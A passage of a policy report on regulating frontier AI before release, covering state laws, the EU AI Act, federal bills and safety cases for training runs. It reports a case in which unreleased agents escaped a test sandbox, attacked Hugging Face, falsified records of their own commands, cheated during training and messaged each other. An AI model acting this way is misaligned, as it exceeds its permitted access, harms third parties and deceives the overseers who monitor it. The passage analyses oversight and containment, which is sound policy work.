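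If Chinese labs are better than ChinaTalk thinks at getting results from little compute, they would fall less far behind on their own. ChinaTalk doubts this, because labs with more compute can run more experiments. The gap could also be larger than the headline figure, because Epoch AI dates models by their public release and American developers often keep their best models in-house for months. ChinaTalk would add about two months to the American lead to account for this.

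Other evidence is broadly consistent with a gap of about half a year. DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was 3 to 6 months behind the frontier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, claimed that its Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models. But a joint US and UK assessment, described in the Council's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, placed Kimi K3 closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities.

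Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought in October 2026, thinks the total American advantage in AI compute, which he estimates at nine to one, is a better measure than a lead of a few months. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Research does not speed up in proportion, since some steps have to wait for others, so he estimates that the American lab's research would be about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, roughly the square root of 3.5. The rest of the advantage is in use, because even with equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many copies as China.

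This advantage would shrink if China obtained more chips. The White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Chinese hardware is catching up, though Huawei's custom network for linking chips has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's. Parrack considers the objection that China might also pool its compute. Four equally sized Chinese labs working as one would have slightly more compute than an American lab with 3.5 times the compute of each.

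On either estimate, how much a rule shrinks the American lead depends on what it delays. ChinaTalk expects limits on compute or on automated research to use up a good part of the lead, but not all of it. Delaying the public release of finished models would shrink it less. If American developers waited six extra months, Chinese labs would also wait about six months for new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. This favours regulating at release, but developers could still use their most capable models in-house during those six months.

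Worry about China is also a reason to require security before release. Parrack warns that a rival could wipe out much or all of the lead overnight by stealing weights or research secrets. Such security would not stop distillation, which works from a model's answers and needs no access to its weights (CNAS 2026). According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says its new safeguards against distillation have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, but this is the company's own early figure. Anthropic also argues that tighter chip controls and less distillation could secure a commanding lead by 2028, and it would profit from both.

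### Which rules the arguments reach

Licensing research would require a developer to get permission before a training run or a major experiment. Lighter duties would let the work go ahead but require the developer to notify the government, secure the weights and report incidents.

| Argument | Against licensing research | Against notice, security and incident reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk grows with users | Moderate: officials' time may do more good at release | Weak: theft and runaway agents need few users |
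| Developers pay for their own accidents | Moderate | Weak: outsiders pay too, and often can't tell whom to blame |
| Existing law already applies | Moderate for small, traceable harms; weak for catastrophes | Weak: reports make the existing law easier to use |
| Officials lack skill | Strong | Weak for notice and reports; moderate where officials must judge whether security is good enough |
| Burden on science and speech | Strong | Weak, if reports leave out research methods |
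| Political abuse | Strong | Moderate: officials could use a report as a pretext |
| Delay helps China | Strong if approval takes months | Weak for reports; security helps protect the lead |

The lighter duties cost little, which is easiest to show for testing and reporting. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, a nonprofit that does similar tests, at about $5 million and $15 million. These are a blogger's estimates, and tests inside a developer may cost more, but both budgets are far smaller than the cost of a frontier training run.

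It is harder to argue that security requirements would be a light burden. Restricting access and keeping track of copies is ordinary good practice, but Parrack cites a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND to argue that developers are not on course to withstand attacks by a determined state and would probably need help to do so. A rule requiring that level of protection could slow research considerably, and the objection about burden would then apply to it too.

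## What current laws and bills require before release

California already imposes several of these lighter duties, and New York and Illinois will follow on 1 January 2027. The European Union has regulated general-purpose models since August 2025, although lawyers disagree about whether its rules cover a model that never leaves its developer. In Congress, comparable rules exist only in bills and drafts. All these measures address the period before release in some way, but whether anyone outside the company learns of a theft or an escape often depends on the wording of a definition.

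### California, New York and Illinois

California's law, usually called SB 53, came first, and the other two states copied most of its wording. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or has begun training one and intends to use that many. A developer can therefore come under the law on the first day of a training run. The operation count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

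The definition of a frontier model is less clear about timing because it refers to a model that "was trained" with that much compute, so a developer might argue that an early checkpoint doesn't qualify yet. That argument would rarely apply for long. In the illustrative run described earlier, 100,000 chips together performed 10²⁰ operations a second, so the model would pass 10²⁶ operations after 10⁶ seconds, or about twelve days.

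Most of the duties before release fall only on "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Because the threshold is based on revenue, these duties do not apply to a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights against both insiders and outsiders, and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use.

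The law sets the same high threshold of casualties or property damage for "catastrophic risk" as the federal discussion draft. But its definition includes risks from developing, storing or using a model, so the law isn't limited to products.

Every frontier developer, large or small, must report "critical safety incidents". But a developer must publish a transparency report on a model only when it deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party. Giving an outside tester access doesn't count as deployment. If OpenAI had used GPT-6.1 Astra internally after shelving it, the company would never have had to publish a report on it.

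The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which names the company, its main owners and its contact people. This filing registers the company but gives officials no veto over the model. The Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out that California's law has no such limit and may therefore apply to developers elsewhere.

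Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The bill text passed between the legislature's chambers, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires registration, as New York does, and adds an annual independent third-party audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together form a national standard in practice, since developers of advanced models will operate in all three states.

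| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Registration before development | No | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for large developers |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe one occurred | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe one occurred |
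| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator accepts |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency; incident reports also go to the Attorney General |
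| Independent audit | No | No | Every year, for large developers |
| Whistleblower protection in the Act | Yes | No | Yes |

California, Illinois and New York exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their freedom-of-information laws and promise the public only a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. All three states let officials pass incident reports to the federal government, but only New York's law lists internal-use summaries among the documents they may pass on. This matters because a state emergency agency can do little with a warning about, for example, automated AI research unless it can share that warning with federal officials.

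### Stolen weights and the injury requirement

SB 53 counts unauthorised access to model weights, or their modification or theft, as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a developer discovers that someone has stolen an unreleased model, this clause therefore does not require it to tell California until someone has been injured or killed. New York and Illinois use the same words.

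California's statute applies the condition of death or bodily injury to both unauthorised access to model weights and loss of developer control, and METR's *Frontier AI regulations* describes it that way. Short summaries can obscure that the condition applies to both. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists unauthorised access to weights "or a loss of developer control resulting in death or bodily injury", which a reader could take to mean that theft is always reportable.

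A developer must tell the authorities within 24 hours if it discovers that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This faster deadline doesn't cover a theft that has hurt nobody either, because such a theft isn't yet a critical safety incident.

SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers defines these incidents more broadly. It also counts a theft of weights that damages property, although a fall in the company's share value doesn't qualify as damage. The chapter protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents, so the broader definition affects who is protected. It doesn't widen the company's duty to report.

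Suppose one of those employees wants to tell the Attorney General about a theft that has hurt nobody. The chapter protects the disclosure if the employee reasonably believes it reveals a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The company's silence about the theft isn't a violation, so the employee would have to show either that danger or that the company broke another rule, for example by ignoring the security practices in its own framework.

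The injury requirement undermines much of the purpose of reporting theft. A warning is most useful between the theft and the first attack, when officials could alert likely targets and help look for the stolen copy. Once people have died, the government will probably know something has happened, though perhaps not which model was involved. The theft of a frontier model is serious enough to justify a short report, even though requiring injury spares the state many trivial ones.

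### Whether California would have heard about Hugging Face

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies the state laws to the July break-in. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm to people or very large property damage, and the break-in caused neither. In the fourth kind, a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

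Every part of this test must be met. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later found that some agents falsified the record of their own commands, which makes deception easier to argue. The evaluation also probably doesn't count as one designed to elicit deception of OpenAI, because it was designed to bring out hacking skills.

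The hardest question is whether catastrophic risk increased. Arnold and Llerena consider a break-in with limited financial loss and no injuries far from the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage the statutes describe. But a model that can and will attack another company unprompted has arguably shown the kind of danger the laws address. Both readings are reasonable, so a developer that preferred to stay silent would have a respectable legal argument for doing so.

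Arnold and Llerena object that this puts the steps in the wrong order. The report is supposed to help officials decide whether to investigate, but a developer may need an investigation to find out whether its model was deceptive or whether the risk has risen. Arnold and Llerena would make theft and loss of control reportable even without any harm, and would choose other reportable events by how much the government is likely to learn from them about a risk. To limit the burden, they suggest that a company could send a brief notice during an emergency and a fuller account afterwards.

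They also find the required contents too thin. California's reporting form asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short, plain statement and whether the event involved internal use. An official could not learn from those answers how hard the sandbox was to escape, whether the model had its refusals removed, or how long the company took to notice. The reporting provisions also don't require the developer to tell the victim, so Hugging Face could have still been waiting for news after the state received a complete, punctual report and kept it confidential.

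Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) view SB 53 more favourably in *Trust but Verify*. They see it as a first step that will produce evidence for later laws, and that evidence may justify waiting for those laws. But they too think California will have to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### The European dispute over in-house models

The EU's AI Act distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which is a model built into something people can use, with an interface and often tools. The distinction matters for internal use because models and systems come under the Act in different ways.

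The EU AI Act covers a system once its provider places it on the market or puts it into service, which Article 3(11) defines to include supply "for own use". For general-purpose models, however, Article 2(1)(a) mentions only "placing on the market". On a literal reading, a company that only uses its own model in-house has not placed it on the market and so has none of the Act's duties for general-purpose models.

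Apollo Research finds this reading unpersuasive. Frontier developers rarely use a model on its own. They give it tools and permissions, which makes it part of a system, and then put that system into service. Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, states that a model integrated into its provider's own system in this way should be considered placed on the market. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, accept this argument and conclude that the Act would cover most models in operational use inside a developer.

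But under the same recital, as reproduced on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are "not essential" to anything it provides to outsiders, as long as the use doesn't affect people's rights. According to the law firm Freshfields, European Commission guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if its provider uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service, or that affect the rights of people in the Union.

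Weil's *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?* gives an example of a model that is covered and one that isn't. In the first, a financial company builds a model that makes investment recommendations. Only its staff use the model, but it is covered because it is essential to the service clients receive. In the second, another company's model helps employees draft internal reports and summarise their work. It isn't covered because it isn't essential to any outside service and doesn't affect anyone's rights.

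It is harder to tell whether the exception covers an AI developer's research model. If the model writes most of the code for the next commercial product, "not essential" is difficult to defend. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. The company has a better case for the exception if the model only tests ideas that may never reach a product.

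Article 2(6) also exempts models and systems that a company builds and uses only for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think this covers models that researchers build to study, for example to learn how neural networks represent information, but not a model that speeds up commercial development. A developer would probably want a broader reading. OpenAI described its main model in the Hugging Face case as a research prototype never meant for the public, which is how a company would describe a model if it wanted this exemption.

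Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service. Kwon and Casper argue that once a company uses a model for real work in-house, it has put the system into service and can't rely on this exclusion. That seems right for ordinary internal use, but an evaluation like ExploitGym is clearly testing. If OpenAI had not yet used the model for anything else, the exclusion might well apply.

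The question was still open in September 2026, when the Hugging Face case led Andrš (2026) to take it up in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. She warned companies not to assume that the Act excludes what they keep in-house. Her warning is sensible, but a regulator shouldn't assume that the Act covers it either, since the important boundaries remain untested.

EU duties for a model that reaches the market begin well before release. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) reports that the Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run, and that the duties apply throughout that lifecycle. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which Article 51 presumes when training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

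The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets out what this means. Its safety chapter requires signatories to assess systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including development, and to report serious incidents such as major cybersecurity breaches even if they have not released the model. A breach does not have to injure anyone to be reportable. But the detailed Model Report, which contains test results and describes the model's capabilities, is due only when the developer places the model on the market. For a model that the company keeps internal, Kwon and Casper expect regulators mainly to see the company's general safety framework, which the Code itself calls a "high-level description".

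### Federal measures

The executive order of June 2026 asks developers for early access to their models, but participation is voluntary. Several bills would create binding duties.

The most developed bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It tightens the frontier-model rules from their earlier discussion draft. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after the bill's introduction and same-day referral to two House committees.

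The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies the states' list of critical safety incidents but drops the requirement that theft of weights or loss of control cause death or injury. Either event would be reportable even if no one was hurt, which is the bill's most important change for unreleased models. The reporting deadline is 72 hours, down from 15 days in the discussion draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute.

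The bill sorts developers into three tiers:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Anyone training above 10²⁶ operations | Incident reports; a transparency report at release |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Also a published framework, registration, an annual audit and reports on risk, including from internal use |
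| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over 36 months | Also continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

The spending test would cover some companies that the state laws miss, such as one with modest sales and a very large research budget. But a developer must meet both tests to count as large, so a laboratory with no revenue would still not need a framework or an audit. The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them, which would be a problem if dangerous models become cheaper to train.

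Under the FRONTIER Act, reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. State attorneys general could opt in to receive them (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). If the Secretary of Commerce found an imminent catastrophic risk, section 8 would allow an order suspending or restricting a model's development, deployment or internal use. Among the measures examined here, this comes closest to a stop order before release, and it would apply even to a model that nobody had applied to sell.

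A separate U.S. House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, introduced on 25 June 2026, would require developers to report dangerous capabilities as well as security breaches and safety incidents, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. Developers could therefore have to report a dangerous capability before anything had gone wrong. The bill leaves the Secretary of Commerce to decide which companies it covers, by setting thresholds in regulations after consulting developers and outside experts.

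The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would give officials the deepest access of any of these bills. Developers would have to give the Department of Energy code, training data and model weights on request. But the bill's main sanction is a ban on deploying a model that doesn't comply, and it defines deployment as releasing the model or giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer". Kwon and Casper conclude that the ban has no force against a model the developer keeps in-house.

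Other proposals include the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), a November 2026 outline from Trahan, a draft bill from Anthropic and a charter framework from Representative Pramila Jayapal. None of these imposes any duties unless Congress turns it into law.

### Three gaps in the rules for internal use

Kwon and Casper examined the EU rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Risk Evaluation Act in January 2026. They found three recurring gaps and traced them all to laws written for products that a company finishes and then sells. Illinois's law and the FRONTIER Act came later and partly close these gaps.

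SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they review risks before deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The law doesn't define "extensively", which could refer to the number of staff using the model, the hours it runs, or how much the company depends on its work. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in the July evaluation, which is extensive by any measure of computing time, but the company could argue that testing a model doesn't count as using it.

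"Extensively" seems to limit only the review before a decision to use the model, though Kwon and Casper treat it as the threshold for regulating internal use. The separate duties to manage the risks of internal use, and to send the state summaries of any assessments, apply to "internal use" without the adverb, so a developer can't avoid them by claiming its use isn't extensive.

The FRONTIER Act removes the word and addresses how the developer decides "whether to internally utilize such model". But it creates a new uncertainty by covering only models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". A company might claim that this excludes a prototype it has tested only in its own data centre. Kwon and Casper noticed similar wording in the Risk Evaluation Act and thought that internal research would arguably count as commerce.

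A single assessment can become outdated as a system changes. A product has versions, and customers complain if it changes without warning. A model used in-house may receive further training every day, new tools the next week and access to another team's agents the week after. Each change can look minor on its own. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a developer assesses in January and changes daily through February. By March, it could be considerably more capable without any single change having required a disclosure.

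The states schedule updates by date, while the Code of Practice requires them after certain events. California expects a summary every three months, though the statute lets the developer propose another reasonable schedule. Under the Code, a developer must update its Model Report when the model's capabilities change materially, for instance because it has gained tools or more computing power. The developer judges whether its earlier safety case has been "materially undermined". Because the Model Report is tied to placing a model on the market, a model that is never released may have no report to update.

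The newest federal bill does little better on this point. It defines a "substantial modification" as "a significant change in how such model is deployed", such as releasing the weights or adding a feature. Deployment again means giving the model to a third party. A month of further training inside the company could make a model much more dangerous without fitting this definition. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write more detailed criteria, but those criteria have to stay within the statute.

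The Risk Evaluation Act's power to demand a model's weights is useful only if officials know that the model exists, and a company could run a model in-house for years without outsiders noticing. Officials also can't make a company answer until they have established that the law covers it, which may require the information they want from the company.

New York's registration rule partly solves this. Through it, the state learns which companies are building frontier models, but Kwon and Casper object that it doesn't reveal what those companies run internally. The disclosure statement must also contain "all the information required by the office", and if the regulator read those words broadly, it might be able to ask each developer for a list of its internal models. Illinois's law has a similar phrase.

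Kwon and Casper also wrote that neither California nor New York could independently verify what developers reported. That is still true, but Illinois will require audits from 2028 and give auditors access to unredacted documents. The audits check whether developers comply with their frameworks and reporting duties, so they can cover internal models. But the rule for keeping audit reports is written for released models. A company must keep the full report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years", which is hard to apply to a model it never deploys.

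The states require a summary of "any" assessment of internal-use risk, so a company that makes few assessments has little to summarise. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a duty rewards companies for looking less closely unless the law also sets a minimum standard for the assessments. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they assess internal risks and to follow that description, but it lets them decide how thorough the assessments should be.

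### The laws applied to three cases

The table shows how these measures would apply to an escape during testing, a theft and long-term internal use, assuming that the developer is large enough for every duty to apply and that each bill passes as introduced.

| Measure | An unreleased model breaks into a third party during a test | A thief copies unreleased weights; no injury yet | A company uses a model heavily and never releases it |
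| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Doubtful: only the deception clause could apply | No incident report | Framework and confidential risk summaries; no public report on the model |
| New York RAISE Act | Doubtful, for the same reason | No incident report | As in California, plus company registration |
| Illinois SB 315 | Doubtful, for the same reason | No incident report | As in New York, plus a yearly audit from 2028 |
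| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Contested: Article 2(8) may exclude testing | Probably reportable as a serious breach if the model is in scope, which is contested | Contested: depends on whether the use is essential to a product or affects people's rights |
| June 2026 executive order | No duty | No duty | No duty; early access is voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Probably reportable as loss of control | Reportable | Framework, audit and risk reports; emergency orders possible |
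| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Probably reportable, if Commerce covers the model | Reportable as a security breach, if Commerce covers the model | Dangerous capabilities reportable, if Commerce covers the model |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Officials can request materials, but there is no release to block | Officials can request materials, but there is no release to block | Officials can request materials, but there is no release to block |

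The answer for the FRONTIER Act in the first case is "probably" because the bill doesn't define "loss of control". In its commentary, the Canary Institute interprets the term to include any case where a model breaks out of its test sandbox. It asks Congress to put that in the text, because otherwise a company could say that it never lost control of a model it was able to switch off.

The FRONTIER Act would also replace state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. This would be a clear improvement in cases where model weights are stolen. But according to the commentary, the bill omits the discussion draft's whistleblower protections, gives Commerce no power to demand documents after an incident, and doesn't make its override of state law conditional on the federal duties remaining in force. If a court struck down the federal transparency rules, states might be unable to restore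 their own.

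## Overseeing training

No American or European law yet requires a developer to get permission for a particular training run. Anyone designing such a requirement, or a lighter one, first has to decide which runs it should cover.

### Choosing the trigger

The usual trigger for oversight is training compute, which for pre-training is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each weight, predicting a token takes about 2 operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the weights takes about 4 more. Many large models use only some of their weights for any one token, and for those models the formula counts only the weights used, called "active" parameters.

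Pre-training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 100 trillion tokens would take 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹⁴ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly above the threshold in the American state laws. If the developer had 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second (a more cautious rate than in the earlier example), together they would perform 4 × 10¹⁹ a second. The run would then take 3 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 35 days.

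Larger runs deserve more attention. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that, at a high level, increasing computing power drives progress in machine intelligence. But a fixed compute threshold becomes a worse measure of ability as methods improve. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, then in three years a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ FLOP using 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below the threshold.

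Reinforcement learning causes a different problem, because models can learn to misbehave during it even though it uses much less compute than pre-training. Suppose the model above generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts at tasks and the developer trains it on all of them. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes 6, so the total is 8 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 13% of the compute for pre-training. OpenAI's agents learned to cheat and to send each other messages during this stage.

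A developer can also repeat this stage on the same base model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hopes to do so with the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra. A trigger that counted only new pre-training would miss these runs. California's law counts later training toward its threshold, but once a model has passed the threshold, the total no longer separates a trivial update from a major run. A better rule would start a new duty whenever a developer begins a large reinforcement learning run on a model the law already covers.

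Spending is a broader measure, since it includes the experiments, data and salaries that the compute of one run leaves out. But it can miss an efficient newcomer. The 35-day run takes about 83 million chip-hours, which would cost $250 million at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. This is a quarter of the three-year spending that would make a company a "large" developer under the FRONTIER Act. Accounts also tend to arrive after the money is spent, so spending is better for identifying companies than for catching a run before it starts.

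Company size has the same weakness, and revenue tests miss laboratories that sell nothing. But size is still a sensible way to decide which developers can afford the more expensive duties.

Expected capability tracks the danger most closely, and some companies already use it. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while a "Critical" one needs them during development too. But it is difficult to know a model's capability early enough. Astra already existed when OpenAI decided on 7 August that it might be Critical, and OpenAI extended its monitoring to all use of the model with tools only after that decision.

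In November 2026 Pachocki proposed perplexity as a measure that developers could track during training. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen, and lower is better. Its logarithm is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for this logarithm as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to resolve open mathematics problems. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

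A regulator could like this measure for its safety, since the model only has to predict text and needs no tools or hacking targets. But OpenAI's figures come from its own private code, and a score of 0.76 on that code can't be compared with another company's score on different text. A regulator would need a secret test text of its own. Perplexity also has much the same limitation as compute. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that training after pre-training can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured at that earlier stage.

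In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), also wants the law to regulate the pace of development. He would let officials block the training of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, and he prefers this to limits on compute. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he suggests no values for the thresholds and leaves them to a qualified agency.

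The best choice is probably to use a fairly low compute threshold to determine who must send a notice, because anyone can check the arithmetic. Test results can then determine which runs need more oversight. The regulator should be able to lower the compute threshold as methods improve, which the FRONTIER Act would not allow.

### When a notice has to arrive

Suppose the law requires 30 days' notice before the 35-day run starts. The regulator then has about 65 days before pre-training ends, which is enough to ask questions and perhaps arrange a visit.

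If the law instead gives the developer until 30 days after the start to send the notice, it can arrive when the run is 86% complete. If the 30 days begin only when the run passes 10²⁶ FLOP, which happens on day 29, the notice can arrive on day 59, more than three weeks after pre-training has finished. With twice as many chips, the run would take 17 days, so even a notice sent 30 days after the start would arrive after the run had finished.

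The duty therefore has to depend on the compute a developer plans to use. This approach has some legal precedent, since California already defines a frontier developer partly by what it intends. A useful notice would include the planned compute, the location of the chips, the tools and network access the model will have, and the name of someone who can halt the run at any hour.

### From a notice to a licence

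A regulator can ask for much more than a notice. Each step in the table adds to the one above it.

| Duty | What the regulator learns | What it can stop | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | Who is training what, where and when | Nothing | A few hours of paperwork |
| Capability forecast | What the developer expects the model to be able to do | Nothing, but a bad forecast can justify a closer look | Staff time and some small trial runs |
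| Tests at set checkpoints | What the model can do part of the way through | The next stretch of training, if the law makes it depend on the results | Computing time, delay and the dangers of testing |
| Safety case before training continues | Why the developer thinks its precautions are good enough | The run, until the argument is convincing | Engineering work, constant monitoring and expert reviewers |
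| Licence to train | All of this, as far as anyone can know it beforehand | The run, before it begins | A wait for every covered run and a large expert staff |

One objection to the second step is that nobody can forecast what a model will be able to do, and this is largely true. Pachocki expects new abilities when log-perplexity reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but he says he doesn't know what they will be. Behaviour is no easier to predict, and GPT-6.1 Astra turned out more deceptive than the model before it.

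A forecast can be useful even if it is wrong. If a model halfway through training can already do what its developer predicted for the end, the developer does not understand the run very well, which is a good reason to pause training and investigate. Without a forecast to compare with the result, the regulator would not have noticed the gap.

Checkpoint tests rely less on prediction. One reasonable schedule is to test the model each time its training compute doubles. In the 35-day run, testers could take copies at 1.5, 3 and 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or roughly days 4, 9 and 17, and a last one at the end. The developer would have to decide whether to pause training until the results are in. If it doesn't, and testers need five days with the copy from day 17, the model will have trained for five more days by the time they report. Early copies are also poor at following instructions, so they may need some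 extra training before testers can learn much about their abilities.

During reinforcement learning, it is often better to test a model when it is about to get new access than when it has used more compute. For example, a developer could test it before it first runs code and again before its agents are allowed to contact each other. These tests need the same containment and monitoring as any other dangerous evaluation, for the reasons seen in the Hugging Face case.

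The law would also have to specify which test results stop a training run, because otherwise a developer could see a bad result and continue. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a review of Amodei's essay, thezvi observes that the major developers already test their models and have outsiders test them too, but he doubts that such tests constrain the developers.

### Safety cases for reinforcement learning

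In other industries, a company often has to argue that its system is safe, and officials check the argument for flaws. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For a training run, the context is the developer's own computers, and the people at risk are mostly outsiders who don't know the run is happening.

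OpenAI endorsed this approach on 28 September 2026, after two months of trouble with its agents. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

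The guidelines ask for three kinds of protection:

- **Training against bad behaviour.** Developers should find and remove tasks that reward cheating, and penalise models that try to exploit the test environment. They should also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested.
- **Containment.** Developers should attack their own sandboxes with checkpoints from the current run, and do the same to every service the model could touch. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that they should keep the agents' records in storage that nobody can alter afterwards.
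- **Monitoring.** A live system should look for dangerous actions and alert a person on call. If nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time, the run should pause by itself.

Several senior managers would review the safety case, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the managers responsible for a run would also answer in their performance reviews for its safety case and any incidents.

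A safety case for the May and June runs would have claimed that the agents could not reach the internet, and some OpenAI staff knew by late May that this was false. Under a sensible rule, the case would have lapsed then, and training would have stopped until someone repaired the sandbox. But this works only if the people who find the problem tell the people who approved the run. The law should therefore require the developer to withdraw a safety case as soon as evidence contradicts it, and to tell the regulator.

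OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers. The company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions. All the vetoes in the plan belong to OpenAI employees, who also want the company to succeed. An outside regulator with a veto would be independent of the company, though it would know less about a training run than the employees do.

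A safety case covers only what its writers choose to argue, and a determined company could make a bad one look convincing. thezvi has the same worry about risk reports in general, because he can't see how to specify one that companies such as Meta or xAI would find hard to game. He also points out that Anthropic already had a safety framework but wrote a separate one to satisfy California's law.

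Fixing the required contents of a safety case too early is also risky. Karnofsky (2024) argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that AI risk management is immature and could take decades to catch up through research alone. He wants companies to adopt rough rules quickly and keep revising them, and he warns against both detailed regulation and waiting. A law could follow most of this advice by fixing when a developer must produce a safety case, who reads it and who can reject it, while letting the regulator revise the required contents every few months. Karnofsky wrote before any frontier model had broken into another company, and the case for waiting is weaker now.

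The main running cost is monitoring, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of the inference compute being monitored (the computing used to run a model rather than adjust its weights). OpenAI took on this large expense without a law requiring it.

### Licences and the precedent of drug trials

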